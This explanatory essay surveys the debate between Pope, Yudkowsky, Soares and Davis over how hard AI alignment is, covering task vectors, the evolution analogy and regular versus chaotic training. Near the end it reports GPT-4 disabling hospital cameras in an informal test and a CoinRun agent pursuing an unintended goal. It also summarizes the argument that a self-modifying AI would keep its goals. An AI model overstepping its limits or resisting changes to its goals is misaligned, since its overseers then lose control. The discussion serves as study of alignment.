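AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People who disagree about how hard this is have cited evidence that neural networks tolerate swapped layers and exchanged parts.

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued on a podcast that advanced AI was almost certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%, published a long reply.

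### Rockets, cryptography and neural networks

Yudkowsky often compares alignment with rocket science and computer security, fields in which one small mistake can ruin everything. Pope answered that machine learning resembles neither and gave five examples:

- Swapping nearby layers of a transformer does little harm, whereas swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins would be disastrous.
- Engineers can combine skills by adding together the weight changes from separate rounds of training.
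- They can join parts of different models without retraining, but nobody could weld the top half of one rocket to the bottom half of another.
- Larger models often learn faster and are more robust.
- Doubling a model's size or its training data, with no other adjustment, usually works.

The second example relies on simple arithmetic. If $\theta_0$ holds a model's original weights and $\theta_A$ its weights after further training on task A, the "task vector" is $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$. A model with weights

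$$\theta_0 + \tau_A + \tau_B$$

is often good at both A and B, and subtracting $\tau_A$ makes a model worse at A. Adding the vectors works best when the changes are small enough not to interfere. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, both 1, and each task raises one of them by 0.1. Separately, each change adds 0.1 to the output, and together they add 0.21, almost exactly the sum. If each task raises its weight by 1, the separate changes add 1 each, but together they add 3.

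Pope concluded that machine learning is a strange field of its own, like quantum mechanics, and that intuitions from other fields are likely to mislead.

One reader of Pope's post found the comparisons superficial. The reader pointed out that engineers choose their modifications to networks, and that truly random ones would damage networks too. The reader also guessed that rockets have plenty of modular parts.

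The reader's other example, about passwords, showed that some rearrangements also work in cryptography. A secure website combines each password $p$ with a random string $s$, called a salt, and stores the result of a scrambling function $H$. Pope had noted that adding the salt after the scrambling makes it nearly useless, because the site then stores $H(p)$ itself, which an attacker can look up in a table of common passwords. But as the reader replied, the salt can go at either end of the password, since $H(sp)$ and $H(ps)$ are both safe.

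The experiments on trained networks mostly support the reader's view. Transformers still work after neighboring middle layers are swapped, but not after the first layer is deleted or every LayerNorm is abruptly removed. Because middle layers take in and output vectors of the same size, swapping two of them is more like swapping two of a rocket's engines than swapping its tank and a fin.

Still, rocket engineers have to design parts to be interchangeable, whereas nobody trained those transformers to work with their layers in a different order. Their tolerance for reordering is therefore a real difference between rocketry and machine learning. It weakens one reason for pessimism about alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment is easy.

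Pope has a separate objection to the comparison with security. A defense that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none because attackers adapt. Training doesn't adapt to defeat the people who run it, so Pope thinks a method that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time is close to a full solution. He makes an exception for users who try to manipulate a finished model, and accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. Another reader replied that training searches for whatever program scores well, and that the choice of data and scoring determines whether that program is an adversary.

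### The analogy with evolution

Pessimists also have evidence about what happens to goals in new situations, but it comes from people. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that humans evolved a taste for sweet and fatty foods, which led their ancestors to eat well. The same taste led people to eat badly once they could invent fast food and Oreos. Soares expects that the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't carry over to the future either.

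Pope thinks this analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, but people acquire most of their habits and values during their own lives. He therefore compares ancient and modern humans to two networks trained on different data, rather than to one trained network tested on new inputs. A child who eats ice cream finds it rewarding and, predictably, learns to like it. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI system for bad actions, though he doesn't claim this is simple to do.

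A reader answered that developers can communicate what they want only through examples, and may not notice which other rules fit those examples. In our ancestors' diet, a taste for sugar and fat favored the same foods as a taste for nourishing food. Similarly, the ambiguous sentences about barking dogs fit two rules of grammar, so networks could learn either one.

### Regular and chaotic training

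In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, according to *IABIED Book Review*, is that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The fourth chapter is about what such an AI would want. In a passage quoted by *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and extremely unlikely to match our own. They also suggest that these preferences might be so chaotic that training the same AI twice would give different results.

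The writer Zack M. Davis disputes this last suggestion. In what he calls a "regular" world, the design and the training data determine what a network learns, and researchers can work out the principles through ordinary experiments before they build anything dangerous. In a "chaotic" world, tiny differences in the path that training takes can produce very different systems. Davis thinks either would have been a reasonable guess in 2006, but that the evidence since then points to a regular world.

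Part of that evidence comes from Moschella and colleagues, who found common representations in separately trained networks. Davis says these networks learn the same internal space. That claim is too strong, because classifiers did much worse on ImageNet when given another network's relative representations.

Davis also cites Draxler and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that a continuous path of low-loss networks can connect the results of different training runs. The runs therefore don't end in isolated valleys, as one might expect if training were chaotic. But a low-loss path doesn't guarantee similar behavior on new inputs. Consider the functions

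$$f_t(x) = x + t\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

for $t$ between 0 and 1, which run from the straight line to the cubic curve in the opening example of inductive bias. All of them fit the three training points perfectly, so the loss is zero all along the path, yet its two ends give very different answers far from those points.

Repeated training runs give mixed evidence about how consistently networks learn the same thing. Most of Mingard and colleagues' million runs ended in one of a few tens of answer lists. But in the experiments on judging whether two shapes are the same, some runs generalized much worse than others.

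Davis's last piece of evidence is the success of a common way to train chatbots, in which one language model rates another's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Davis argues that this success would be hard to explain if training were as unpredictable as the book suggests.

### Predictable but unintended

The exchange began with an essay that used a drawing to make the book's argument that many different AIs could pass the same test, so developers shouldn't expect to get the one they had in mind. Davis objected that the number of possibilities alone doesn't support this conclusion, because training strongly favors some of them.

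The seven-bit experiments show why. When a network is trained on half of the 128 inputs, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training data perfectly, whatever the network's starting weights. Yet when the correct function was simple, the size of those weights strongly affected how well tanh networks did on the other half. To make the argument sound, its proponents have to explain which of the fitting functions training tends to find, and why the intended one isn't among them.

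A member of MIRI's staff replied that the conclusion still holds, because developers don't know how to choose data that would make an AI value human flourishing above everything else. The simplest function that fits their data might therefore seem very strange to them, even if training finds it every time. The staff member thinks the research Davis cites suggests that AI systems will be efficient, but not that they will be nice.

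This reply holds even if the world isn't chaotic. In the invented example of color and shape, if a developer wanted design A to label by shape but supplied only pictures in which the two cues agreed, its failure to do so would be highly predictable.

Davis accepts much of this, and considers it quite probable that AI will kill everyone. Davis expects the risk that developers will reward the wrong thing, and get more of it, to grow as they rely less on human writing and more on rewards. The disagreement is about the cause of the danger, which affects what to do about it. If training shapes goals in a regular way, experiments on small models could show which data lead to which goals, but if the process is chaotic, even repeating a successful procedure might fail.

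Evidence about training can't settle every part of the book's argument. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to change itself would use its current preferences to decide what to become. An AI that wanted to bake 300-meter-tall cheesecakes would see that keeping this goal leads to such cheesecakes, so it would have no reason to give it up. They suggest that small differences could also grow at this stage, much as some people report that a thought they had at five or six shaped their adult philosophy.

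Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty of predicting an AI's goals "overdetermined", meaning that several independent causes would each be enough to produce it. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, elsewhere in the supplement, summarizes the chapter more modestly, saying that an AI's preferences will be weird and at least slightly different from what anyone intended. This claim could be true in either of Davis's worlds.

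### Capabilities, familiar behavior and goals

Much of this dispute conflates three claims about a network that someone has altered, retrained or put to a new use. The first is that it keeps its capabilities, so that it scores about as well as before. The second is that it still behaves the same way on familiar inputs, which requires the same individual answers as well as equal scores. The third is that it keeps its goals or values in new situations, where the training data no longer determine what it should do. The table shows what the evidence on each side measures.

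| Evidence | Who cites it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping nearby layers | Pope | Performance on familiar text |
| Adding task vectors | Pope | Skill at the tasks used in training |
| Joining separately trained networks | Pope and Davis | Accuracy on familiar kinds of input |
| Low-loss paths between networks | Davis | Average error on familiar kinds of data |
| Training on another model's ratings | Davis | Everyday behavior of chatbots |
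| The human taste for junk food | Soares | Goals in a new situation, but in people |

Most of the optimists' evidence supports the first claim, and some supports the second. Lad and colleagues tested the second claim more directly than Pope's examples did. They found that language models' top predictions usually stayed the same after small changes to the models' layers. None of this evidence shows what goals a network would pursue in circumstances unlike its training.

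In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with parables and analogies instead of evidence. The junk-food example at least concerns goals in a new situation, but if Pope is right about evolution, it provides little evidence about how a trained network would generalize.

Pope offers two results that come closer to the third claim. In the first, more pretraining made the language model RoBERTa more likely to learn grammatical rules from a limited set of examples and less likely to rely on superficial cues. This is good evidence that pretraining can favor the intended rule when the examples also fit other rules, but it doesn't show that the same is true of goals.

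The second is an informal test of whether GPT-4 would protect itself from manipulation. In an imagined hospital, it could turn off cameras that might expose it to harmful inputs. In roughly 20% of attempts, it answered that it couldn't control the cameras. In the rest, it turned them off about half the time, and it nearly always said it would alert the staff. Pope had adjusted the scenario to get usable answers, and a model may not do what it says it would.

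Game-playing agents provide a more direct test. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but instead of pursuing the intended goal, it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers changed only the levels, not the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different design would have learned a different goal.

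Experiments that changed a network's design have tested simpler things than goals. Changing the activation function altered which cue a network relied on and how it handled unusually strong distractors. To test goals, researchers could train agents of several designs on the same ambiguous levels, with many seeds for each design, and then move the coin. If nearly every agent ran to the end of the level regardless of design, the result would be regular in Davis's sense but not what the developers wanted.
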